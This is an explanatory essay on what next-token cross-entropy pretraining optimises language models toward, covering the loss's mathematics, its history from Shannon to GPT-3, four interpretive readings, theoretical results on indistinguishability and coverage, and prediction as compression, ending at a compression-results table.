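# What next-token cross-entropy pretraining optimises language models toward

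## The training objective, why it was adopted and four readings of it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Given "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text.

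Developers train such a network in two broad phases. In pretraining, the first and longest, they run it over a large body of existing text and adjust its parameters (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) so that it gives more probability to the tokens that come next. This produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent, partly by example and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and an algorithm adjusts it toward those that score well. Researchers agree on this procedure but disagree about what pretraining produces: a compressor of text, a model of the world, a simulator of the people and processes that write text, or an imitator of the text itself.

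### The loss

The quantity that pretraining lowers is the cross-entropy loss, also called log loss. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens predicted, xᵢ is the token at position i, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave that token based only on the tokens before it. The loss is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. Many papers use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

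If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its losses on them are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which total 6 and average 2. Perplexity, another common measure, is 2 raised to the average loss. Here it is 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The three probabilities multiply to 1/64, the probability the model gave the whole text, and minus the base-2 logarithm of 1/64 is again 6. Lowering the total loss over the tokens is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole text.

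The formula penalises confident misses heavily. The loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gave it probability 1/2, about 6.6 bits if it gave it 1/100, and infinite if it gave it zero. To keep its loss low, a model therefore has to leave some probability on continuations other than the most likely one. The formula also contains no term for truth, so if the training text has a mistake in it, a model that gave the mistake a higher probability gets a lower loss.

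In a chunk of training text, each token after the first is the correct answer for a prediction based on the tokens before it. A chunk of five tokens therefore yields four predictions, as Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and educator, explains. A mask prevents the prediction at each position from using later tokens, so a single pass through the network gives a prediction at every position. The training program then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next batch of text.

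### How the objective came into use

Before neural networks were trained to predict text, Claude Shannon tested how well people could do it. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, and supplied the right character after each miss. The subject got 89 of 129 right, and missed mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the line of thought can branch. In a longer version, the subject kept guessing until the answer was right. Shannon used the number of guesses to estimate the entropy of English, which is the uncertainty that would remain for even the best predictor. With 100 preceding characters known, he put it between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, though he warned of considerable sampling error. If all 27 symbols (the letters and the space) were equally likely, the figure would be about 4.8.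 The compression reading starts from his observation that an exact twin of the subject could recover the whole passage from a record of the misses alone, so a good predictor can also serve as a code.

By 2003 engineers were using next-word probabilities in speech recognition and translation systems. They usually took them from tables of how often a word followed the two before it. Such tables were little help with new combinations, and nearly every long combination is new, since a full table for ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about 10⁵⁰ entries. To get better probabilities, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). The network learned a list of numbers for each word, so that words with similar roles got similar numbers. Having seen "The cat is walking in the bedroom", it could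 then raise the probability of "A dog was running in a room". They trained it by maximising the log-probability of the text, which is the modern objective, with an added penalty on large weights.

In 2018, OpenAI used the objective to prepare its first GPT for other tasks, such as answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Labelled examples of such tasks are scarce, but unlabelled text is abundant. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues therefore pretrained a network on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further on each task. It beat the previous best result on 9 of 12 tasks. Without pretraining, the average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9, so the network clearly learned something useful from the books.

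"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" (2018) called it "unclear what type of optimization objectives are most effective" for learning representations that transfer to other tasks, since next-word prediction, translation and discourse coherence had each done best on different tasks. It offered a hypothesis for why next-word prediction transferred, which was that the network learns to perform many tasks because doing so improves its predictions. To test this, the researchers used the pretrained network with no further training. To classify a sentence's sentiment, for example, they appended the word "very" and checked whether "positive" or "negative" got the higher probability. Scores on such tests rose steadily during pretraining, which fits the hypothesis but does not show what the network had learned to achieve them.

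Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave an argument for the hypothesis in the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. A task can be written out as text, such as an instruction to translate into French, then an English sentence, then the French one. Ordinary supervised training scores a model only on the French sentence, while next-token training scores it on every token. A model that predicts every token as well as possible must also predict the French tokens as well as possible, so the best score on the general objective includes the best score on translation. Web pages contain many such demonstrations by accident, e.g. a news story that quotes a politician in French and then gives the English. Radford and colleagues said the open problem was whether training would get near that best score in practice. In small trials of the idealised set-up, large enough models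 learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. They called the idea "our speculation" when applied to real web text. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, then scored 55 on a reading-comprehension test, matching or beating three of four baseline systems, without using the test's 127,000 available training examples.

Scale then became the main reason for adopting the objective. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power; doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%. A laboratory could now estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why the trend holds, and they left it to others to find out whether a lower loss improves performance on tasks people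 care about. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the cause of the trend as an open question.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reasoned that since loss improves with scale and correlates with performance on many tasks, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt might plausibly improve with scale too. They trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and found that this ability did improve. On a trivia test, the model's accuracy rose from 64.3% with only an instruction to 71.2% with worked examples, with no change to its parameters. They used a left-to-right model because it is straightforward to sample from and to compute likelihoods with, but conceded that models that read in both directions might do better on some tasks.

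Brown and colleagues also criticised the loss for weighting every token equally. Suppose only one token in a 1,000-token document holds the answer to a question. Raising its probability from 1/2 to nearly 1 reduces the loss by about one bit, as does raising the probability of a comma from 1/4 to 1/2. For this and other reasons, they expected pure prediction to hit limits, and they suggested adding reinforcement learning and objectives learned from people, which is roughly what post-training now does. They also could not tell whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or only recognises one from pretraining. They thought it probably learns to unscramble words from the prompt, but clearly learned to translate in pretraining.

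The objective needs no hand-labelled data, what models learn from it transfers to other tasks, and scaling up brings predictable improvements. These are good reasons to use it, but they are compatible with quite different accounts of what it produces.

### Four readings

The compression reading holds that pretraining yields general ability because it optimises for a short description of the data. A predictor can shorten a text only by finding its regularities, which in human writing include grammar, arithmetic and much of how people behave. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, came close to this view in a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that to compress the statistics of text, one has to understand what in the world creates them. The reading is testable because it ties ability to the loss. If it is right, two models that reach the same loss on the same text should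 be about equally able. Large, consistent differences between such models would mean that something other than compression accounts for the ability.

The world-modelling reading holds that predicting text well forces a model to represent internally the states of affairs behind the text. The blogger Scott Alexander defends it in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). His example is a child who learns to add partly because only addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". He argues that a model under the same pressure probably ends up with something like a world model too.

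Others doubt that text prediction is the right objective. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, favours systems that predict an abstract summary of their input and discard unneeded detail (Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, July 2026). The strongest evidence against the world-modelling reading would be a network that predicts the output of some known process almost perfectly without representing that process's state internally.

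On the simulation reading, a pretrained model simulates the processes that write text, including the characters in it, but is not itself one of them. The name comes from the pseudonymous writer Janus, whose argument Astral Codex Ten summarises with a story. A user asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a good one. In Janus's account, the model was continuing a text both times rather than trying to answer, and the second text implied that a clever speaker was about to talk. The anecdote is weak evidence, since a fuller prompt may help for other reasons. But the reading predicts that a base model's knowledge, manner and apparent aims will shift with the author that the context implies. If a base model kept the same aims whichever author was implied, that would be strong evidence against the reading.

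On the imitation reading, pretraining teaches a model to reproduce the patterns of its training text, including the errors and limits, and nothing deeper. Sebastian Raschka states a mild form when he writes that the objective teaches a base model "to approximate patterns in its training text", without claiming that this is all it learns. The slogan "stochastic parrot", which Alexander's essay attacks, expresses the strong form, which does make that claim. If the strong form is right, a model's success on a problem should depend on how often the training text contains something similar. A base model that did equally well on common and rare versions of the same problem, where both are equally hard, would be evidence against it.

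The readings overlap, and people move between them. In the 2023 interview, Sutskever was responding to the suggestion that a next-token predictor can at best match the people it learned from. He moved from compressing statistics to understanding "the underlying reality" behind a token, and then to a model that could work out what an imaginary person of great insight would do, which is close to simulation. When Patel interviewed him again in November 2025, he offered inadequate generalisation as a partial explanation for why models do better on evaluations than in real use. He was speaking of models after reinforcement learning, so he was not withdrawing his earlier argument, but the remark suggests a wider gap between what good prediction would require and what existing models have learned.

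### Three meanings of "optimises toward"

The phrase "optimises toward" can obscure that gap and other distinctions. The claim that pretraining optimises a model toward truth, or toward imitation, may be about what the loss scores best, what training actually produces, or what the trained model pursues, if it pursues anything. Each of these needs a different kind of evidence.

One can work out mathematically, without training a network, which model would have the lowest loss. It is the model whose probabilities equal those of the training distribution, because the loss is the text's entropy plus a KL divergence that is zero only when the two match. The GPT-2 paper's argument about translation concerns this ideal model, as does any argument that begins "to predict this text perfectly, a model would have to know…". Even if such an argument is sound, it may reveal little about an actual network,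 which does not predict perfectly.

The model that training produces depends on the data, the network's size and architecture, and when the developers stop. GPT-2 still underfitted its training text when Radford and colleagues reported on it, so more training would have lowered the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that developers use computing power most efficiently if they stop training when the loss is still about 10% above what the same network would eventually reach. Tokens also differ in value, and a network with limited capacity may get the comma right but miss the answer, while a perfect predictor gets both right.

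Architecture also makes a difference. When the GPT-1 team put an LSTM, an older type of network, through the same two-stage procedure, its average score was 5.6 points lower than GPT-1's, so the objective alone does not determine the result. The comparison does not isolate inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, because the two networks may not have fitted the data equally well. The world-modelling and imitation readings are mainly claims about what training produces, so only experiments and measurements on trained networks can decide between them.

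The training objective does not settle what the model itself pursues, and Scott Alexander explains why in Astral Codex Ten with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk may use the same brain to choose celibacy. Similarly, a network shaped by next-token prediction need not contain anything like the thought "what will the next token be?". Alexander's example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The study found that the model tracks its position in the line along a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. Predicting a line break is literally a next-token task, yet even here the mechanism is nothing like a table of which token tends to follow which.

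The example is good evidence against one crude picture of how the network works, but it isn't evidence about whether the network has goals, since a network can compute a position in a line with or without them. The analogy with evolution has the same limit. It shows that a trained system's aims can differ from the criterion that shaped it, but it doesn't show whether a base model has aims at all.

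The three questions have different answers when a base model continues a blackmailer's letter. The loss is lowest for a model that gives each possible next sentence the probability it has among letters of that kind. Training produces a network that does this approximately, by a mechanism that researchers have to discover. The blackmailer wants money, and the model has to keep track of that to continue the letter well, but it can do so without wanting money itself.

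## What the mathematics of the loss settles and leaves open

The loss is lowest when a model's probabilities equal those of the training distribution. The proof is short and can be used to check several common claims about what pretraining optimises models toward.

### Entropy plus KL divergence

Take a single context. Let p(y) be the probability that token y follows it in the training distribution, and q(y) the probability that the model gives to y. Token y turns up with probability p(y) and then costs the model −log q(y), so the expected loss is −Σ p(y) log q(y). Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits this in two:

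−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log (p(y)/q(y))

The first term on the right is the entropy, which does not contain q, so no change to the model affects it. The second is the KL divergence, which is never negative. This follows from ln x ≤ x − 1, which holds for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q(y)/p(y) and averaging over p gives Σ p(y) ln (q(y)/p(y)) ≤ Σ (q(y) − p(y)), which is at most 0, and the KL divergence is minus the left-hand side. The divergence is zero only if q(y) = p(y) for every token.

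Suppose the text in some context continues with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A model that predicts 70/30 has a loss of 0.51 bits when A comes and 1.74 bits when B comes, an average of 0.88. A model that predicts 90/10 has a loss of only 0.15 bits on A but 3.32 on B, an average of 1.10. The difference of 0.22 bits is the second model's KL divergence from the true distribution.

Now suppose that B is a mistake, such as a wrong date that many writers repeat. Shifting probability from B to A because A is true still increases the loss, so a model that cannot distinguish between sources does best by assigning B a probability of 30%. If half of the occurrences come from encyclopaedias, where B appears 5% of the time, and half from forums, where B appears 55% of the time, a model that separates the two can reduce its average loss from 0.88 bits to 0.64. The loss therefore favours a model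 that can tell when a writer is likely to be wrong. This may take more knowledge than repeating the mistake everywhere, but the model has to use that knowledge to predict the mistake.

The same argument applies to any distribution the loss averages over, and for a fixed collection of text that distribution is given by counts. Izzo (2026) notes in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that a model with no restrictions would minimise the training loss by assigning each token a probability equal to the fraction of times it followed that exact context in the collection. Most long contexts occur only once, so this model would assign probability 1 to the token that came next. It would reproduce its training text and have no prediction for a new sentence.

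Trained networks only partly resemble the table. Izzo compared it with the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and have public training data. On 20% of the test contexts, the two sets of probabilities were almost identical, differing by at most 0.0056 in total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of tokens). This share would not apply to ordinary text, because Izzo sampled contexts evenly across bands of length and frequency. Agreement generally rose with scale and training, but on a long tail of contexts the two differed widely. Some models were also compared across training runs that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. For the larger of these models, the runs were closer to one another than to the table. So at least part of the difference from the table is systematic, and the loss alone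 does not explain it.

### The cost of missing a possibility

The logarithm makes the loss asymmetric. If A and B are equally likely and a model predicts 99/1, the KL divergence is 2.33 bits. If A comes 99% of the time and the model predicts 50/50, it is 0.92 bits. With 99.9/0.1 in place of 99/1 in both cases, the first figure rises to 3.98 bits and the second to only 0.99. The penalty for neglecting a real possibility has no upper limit, but predicting 50/50 between two tokens adds at most 1 bit, even when one of them always comes.

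This affects what a network does when it cannot match the data. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) proved that once training has settled at a minimum, the average entropy of a model's predictions equals its average loss on the training data. The final layer of a language model gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above 1 sharpens every prediction, and a number slightly below 1 flattens it. At a minimum neither change can lower the loss, so the average score of the tokens in the data must equal the average score of the tokens the model would generate. The loss is the average logarithm of the softmax total minus the first of these averages, and the entropy is the same logarithm minus the second,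 so the loss and the entropy are equal.

The loss also equals the text's entropy plus the KL divergence, which measures how far the model is from matching the text, so the model's entropy exceeds the text's by exactly that divergence. A model that cannot tell encyclopaedias from forums predicts 70/30 in both. Its entropy is 0.88 bits, the same as its loss, while the text's entropy is 0.64 bits. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed the identity in pretraining runs. The identity concerns averages, so a model can still be overconfident in particular contexts.

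Some methods for training a small model to copy a larger one use the reverse divergence, Σ q(y) log (q(y)/p(y)). This penalises the small model for placing probability on tokens to which the larger model assigns low probability, and it usually makes the small model's predictions narrower than the larger model's. Computing it requires p(y), which developers of a base model do not have because they have only samples of text.

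Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, described the same lopsidedness in terms of reinforcement learning. At each token, cross-entropy adjusts the model just as a reward of 1/q(y) for the correct token and zero for any other would, where q(y) is the probability the model gave the correct token. The reward is 2 if that probability was 1/2, and 100 if it was 1/100. They then changed the reward and pretrained models with up to 20 billion parameters. The altered versions reached similar perplexity but had different entropies, so perplexity did not determine how widely a model spread probability across possible next tokens. After later reinforcement learning on mathematics, the models with lower entropy reasoned better than those with higher entropy. The altered objectives are no longer cross-entropy, so Zucchet and Linderman's identity does not apply to them.

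### From single tokens to whole documents

A model's probability for a document is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens:

q(x₁, …, xₙ) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is why lowering the total next-token loss raises the probability of the whole document. The rule also works in reverse, since the probabilities of whole documents determine the next-token probabilities. The correct probability of a first word is the sum of the probabilities of all the documents that begin with it. Suppose there are only four documents: "warm day" and "cold night", each with probability 0.4, and "warm night" and "cold day", each with probability 0.1. Then "warm" has probability 0.4 + 0.1, or 0.5, and "day" follows it with probability 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

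Predicting the next token and giving the right probability to the whole document therefore have the same minimiser. The ideal model's paragraphs would be as coherent as those in the training text, so the objection that language models optimise only for the next word, and not for a coherent paragraph, does not apply to it. However, the equivalence ignores limits on computation, and some next tokens, such as the prime factors of a large number, may be too hard to compute.

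An imperfect model's errors add up over a document. The KL divergence for a document is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over prefixes from real documents. An excess loss of 0.01 bits per token comes to 10 bits over 1,000 tokens, so the model typically gives a real document of that length about a thousandth of the probability it should have. It is not obvious from the formula whether such a model writes sound paragraphs.

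### Passing every small test

Cao and Vempala (2025) address this with a theorem in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. The theorem is about distinguishers. A distinguisher is a function that takes a prefix and the k tokens after it and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 if those tokens contain an arithmetic error. Suppose the model generates the next k tokens after prefixes from real documents. The distinguisher's advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations than on the real ones, averaged over documents and positions. If it outputs 1 on 9% of the model's continuations and 2% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.07. The model is ε-indistinguishable from the training distribution if no distinguisher of a given size has an advantage larger than ε in absolute value.

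A very low KL divergence would guarantee this. If δ is the divergence per token, measured with natural logarithms, the advantage over k tokens is at most √(kδ/2). A δ of at most 0.0002 therefore keeps the advantage to 0.1 or less over 100 tokens. But nobody can check whether a model's δ is that low, because nobody knows the entropy of the text.

Cao and Vempala proved that minimising the loss is enough for indistinguishability, even if the remaining divergence is unknown. For any k and ε, and any limits on the distinguishers' size and running time, their procedure picks a network size at random from a set range. It minimises the loss at that size and at the next size up. If the larger network's loss is lower by less than ε²/4k, the procedure keeps the smaller network; otherwise it moves up another step. With probability at least 0.9, two sizes are enough and the resulting model is ε-indistinguishable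 to every distinguisher within the limits. The required network size grows polynomially with k, 1/ε and the distinguishers' size, and does not depend on document length.

The proof uses boosting, which turns any successful distinguisher into a better model. Given a distinguisher with advantage α, one can build a new model that divides the document into blocks of k tokens, multiplies the probability of each flagged block by e^(−α), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example above, this would reduce the model's rate of flagged blocks from 9% to about 8.4%. Cao and Vempala showed that such a step lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token, and that a network only slightly larger than the original can carry it out by running the original and the distinguisher together.

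So if the best network of some size fails a test by more than ε, a slightly larger network has a loss lower by more than ε²/4k. The loss starts no higher than that of a uniform guess and cannot fall below zero, so such drops can happen at only a limited number of sizes. If we pick a size at random from ten times that many, the chance that the best network of that size fails a test by more than ε is at most one in ten. This holds even if nobody finds the test or knows that it exists.

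This is strong evidence against one form of the imitation reading, in which the objective rewards only surface patterns. If the training text contains correct derivations and a small network can check them, a model that passes every small test has to write correct derivations nearly as often as the text does. But a model can also fail by being correct too often. If 30% of the derivations in the text are wrong, a model that gets them all right fails the test, just as a model that drops the mistaken B has a higher loss. The theorem also does not show how a network achieves the match, so it does not establish the world-modelling reading.

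Its conditions do not closely match practice. It covers recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a memory, whereas most large language models are transformers. It also assumes that training finds the best network of a given size on the true distribution. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts parameters step by step to reduce the loss and is not guaranteed to find that network. Cao and Vempala left open how much text would be needed. The size bound contains a factor of k²/ε⁴, which is 10¹² for k = 100 and ε = 0.01. The running time can grow exponentially with k, which they think is unavoidable for some kinds of text.

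The most important condition for deployed models is that every test begins with a prefix from the training distribution. A user's prompt or a long passage written by the model may be unlike any such prefix. The advantage is also an average, so at ε = 0.01 a model could produce a disastrous continuation one percentage point more often than the text does and still pass.

### Coverage of good answers

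Developers often care less about a model's typical output than about whether it can produce a good answer at all. They can sample many answers and keep the best, and reinforcement learning can make an answer more likely only if the model already gives it sometimes. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether minimising the loss leaves enough probability on good answers.

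They measured this with a coverage profile. Let x be a prompt and y a response from the data, and let N be the number of attempts the model gets:

Cov_N = probability that p(y | x)/q(y | x) ≥ N

The coverage profile is the share of responses in the data that the model produces at least N times too rarely, so despite the name a lower value is better. If a proof has probability 1/100 in the data and 1/10,000 in the model, the ratio is 100, so the proof counts as missed at N = 50 but not at N = 1,000. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, whereas the coverage profile measures how often the ratio is very large. Chen and colleagues proved that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, provided that the data contains good answers often enough.

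A low KL divergence guarantees some coverage. With natural logarithms, the bound is

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N)

If the KL divergence of a whole response is 0.5 and N is 1,000, the model misses at most 8.5% of responses. But this divergence usually grows with the length of the response. At 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 10, and the bound rises to 170%, which is useless because the model cannot miss more than 100% of responses.

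Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is infinite. Suppose a response is 1 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise 0, and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of them is a 1. If none is, the model that best fits the training set gives 1 a probability of zero, so its KL divergence from the true distribution is infinite. Yet the model misses only one response in a thousand, so its coverage profile is 0.001 at every N.

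Chen and colleagues' general result, the coverage principle, is that models trained to maximise the likelihood of the data tend to reach good coverage faster than a low KL divergence. This is because when a model gives a training example a probability N times too low, its log-likelihood falls by about log N compared with the true distribution. A model with many such examples therefore cannot be the best fit to the data. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The final KL divergence rose in proportion to path length, mostly because a small share of graphs were too hard to learn, while coverage was about the same at all three lengths.

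A second experiment had the opposite outcome. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data always used one of them. In 90% of the graphs the right choice followed one rule about odd and even numbers, and in the other 10% it followed the reverse rule. The prompt contained a clue to which rule applied, but it was too hard for the model to learn. Chen and colleagues first trained the model on a balanced mixture that included both kinds of graph, then continued with the 90/10 mixture, using the same next-token loss. The KL divergence kept falling, but coverage improved at first and then worsened as the model moved probability away from the rarer kind.

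A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If a model cannot predict which rule applies and splits its probability evenly between the two resulting paths, its loss is 1 bit per path. Every correct path has probability 1/2, so the model misses none at N = 5. If the split moves to 90/10, the model's predictions improve and its loss falls to 0.47 bits, but the rarer tenth of the correct paths now have probability 1/10, and the model misses all of them at N = 5.

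This does not contradict the coverage principle, because its main theorem assumes that some model in the class being trained matches the data exactly, and here the network could not. The theorem also concerns the best fit to the data. For a single pass of gradient descent, Chen and colleagues proved that coverage can get worse as sequences get longer, even in a simple linear model, and that changing the size of each step fixes this. The saved version of a model with the lowest loss is also not always the best one to keep. On the graph task, a procedure that compared versions by coverage chose ones that did better over many attempts than the version with the lowest KL divergence.

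### What the loss leaves free

All these results concern prefixes that occur in the data. If a prefix has probability zero there, the loss never includes a prediction made after it, so whatever a model predicts at that point leaves the loss unchanged. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested what models do after such prefixes by training a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". These strings follow two rules. The numbers of a's and b's match, and an a never comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so no training string begins with it, but a model could still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's.

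The transformer completed prompts of this kind in line with the first rule 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs, while an untrained network never did. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models, each with an additional objective, one meant to encourage the behaviour and the other to discourage it. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the first model, but their success rates on the unusual prompts differed greatly. The loss therefore does not determine the behaviour, so the 43.7% must come from the inductive bias of the architecture and training method.

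Hardly any prefix in real text is strictly impossible, which makes the perfect minimiser unique but does little to constrain a model that is only close to it. If a type of prompt accounts for one prediction in a billion, and a model gives the right continuation there a probability of one in a million, the model loses about 20 bits on each such prediction, which adds only 0.00000002 bits to its average loss. Reizinger and colleagues proved a result of this kind for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They started from a distribution that has this ability by construction and showed that, for any positive KL divergence, there is another distribution within that distance that fails at the task when the prompt is long enough. A low loss on its own therefore cannot explain why language models learn from their prompts.

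Two models can make almost the same predictions and still have different internal representations. If their probabilities are exactly equal, then under a mild condition their representations just before the final layer are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly equal. They constructed pairs of models whose representations differ by a fixed amount that no linear transformation can remove, while the KL divergence between the two models' predictions shrinks towards zero as the vectors representing the output tokens get longer.

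Nielsen and colleagues also found marked differences of this kind between image classifiers that performed about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so scale may reduce differences that the loss allows. These differences matter for the world-modelling reading because they mean that we cannot tell what a network represents from a low loss alone.

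Something other than the loss then has to select among the solutions, and in simple cases mathematicians can work out what training selects. Thrampoulidis (2024) did so in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, where each context is a fixed list of numbers and training adjusts only the final layer, which turns that list into a score for each token. In the data, "doctor" or "lawyer" might follow the context "She is excellent at her role as a", but "run" never does. To reach the lowest possible loss, the model has to match the frequencies of the tokens that do occur and give the others a probability of zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the model can only approach the minimum, by making some of its weights larger and larger. If the lists are long enough compared with the number of distinct contexts, the weights can grow in any of infinitely many directions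 to do this.

The loss can approach its minimum in many ways, and gradient descent takes one of them. Thrampoulidis proved that the weights separate into two parts. One part settles at finite values, where the difference between the scores of two tokens that both follow a context equals the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. If "doctor" follows 70% of the time and "lawyer" 30%, the difference approaches ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The other part grows without limit, in the direction that separates tokens that follow a context from tokens that do not by the widest margin for a given overall size of the weights. Minimising the loss does not require the widest margin. In a small example with three contexts and five words, a word that followed only one context ended up with a vector pointing almost the same way as that context's. The geometry of the learned vectors thus reflected which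 words follow which contexts, and it could affect predictions in contexts outside the training data.

The theorem assumes that the final layer can match the frequencies exactly and can separate the tokens that occur from those that do not. This assumption generally holds if each context is described by more numbers than there are distinct contexts, but a large language model uses far fewer, so it may not hold there. The theorem also treats these descriptions as fixed, whereas pretraining changes them. The solution depends on how training adjusts the weights. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, a 2026 paper, cites earlier proofs that, in ordinary classification, gradient descent finds the widest margin when the size of the weights is measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. With Adam, a widely used method that adapts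 the step for each weight, the solution has the widest margin when size is measured by the largest single weight. Two developers could therefore use the same data, architecture and loss but different adjustment methods, and end up with models that treat an unfamiliar context differently.

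## Prediction as compression, the proof and its reach

A program can use a language model's predictions to store a text in a file whose length in bits is almost exactly the model's total loss on that text. The compression reading starts from this result, which nobody disputes, but people disagree about what it implies about the model's abilities.

### From probabilities to a file

The standard method, arithmetic coding, turns a text into a number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each a share as wide as its probability under the model. It keeps the share of the token that comes first, divides that share among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text.

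The three tokens in the earlier example had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. If the first token's share is the upper half of the interval, the interval shrinks to the stretch from 1/2 to 1. If the second token has the second quarter of that half, the interval shrinks to the stretch from 5/8 to 6/8. If the third token has the fourth eighth of that stretch, the final interval runs from 43/64 to 44/64. Its width is 1/64, the product of the three probabilities. Every number in it begins 0.101011 in binary, so the encoder can store the text as the six digits 101011. The first digit identifies the first token, the next two the second and the last three the third, which matches their losses of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

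To recover the text, the decoder needs the same model. It divides the interval as the encoder did and, because the stored number lies in the upper half, outputs the first token. It then gives that token to the model, gets probabilities for the second, and repeats.

In this example the intervals line up with the binary digits. Usually they do not, and the encoder needs up to 2 extra bits for the whole file. On average, a file is therefore at most 2 bits longer than the text's entropy plus the model's KL divergence. For a text of a million tokens, lowering the loss by 0.01 bits per token shortens the file by 10,000 bits.

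This proof covers every model, even one that gives all tokens the same probability and so defines a long code. Training on cross-entropy is therefore training for compression, whatever else it may be. But the proof does not depend on how the model produced its probabilities, so it does not show that a model with a short code understands the text or can do anything besides predict similar text.

A compressor can also serve as a predictor. If appending a token barely lengthens the compressed file, one can treat that token as likely. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used gzip, a common file compressor, in this way to complete images. The results were much noisier than a language model's.

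*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that this problem extends beyond gzip. Next-token prediction is equivalent to monotone compression, in which the compressed files sort into the same alphabetical order as the originals. Arithmetic coding has this property, and any efficient compressor that has it yields an equally good efficient predictor. Other compressors may not yield one. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, on which cryptography depends), then an efficient program can compress some sources of text perfectly, yet every efficient predictor has an excess loss on them that grows in proportion to the text's length.

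For example, a file might contain a long string of random-looking digits, followed by the short key from which a program computed them. A compressor that reads the whole file can store the key alone. A model reading from left to right reaches the digits before the key and cannot predict them without it. Next-token training therefore rewards only regularities that a model can exploit in reading order, so the slogan "language modelling is compression" is a little too broad.

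### Counting the model's own size

The decoder needs the model as well as the compressed file, so a fair comparison with gzip may have to count the model's size too. Delétang and colleagues reported results with and without the model's size included. Their largest model was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on websites, books and code. They used it to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size.

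| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, with the model counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

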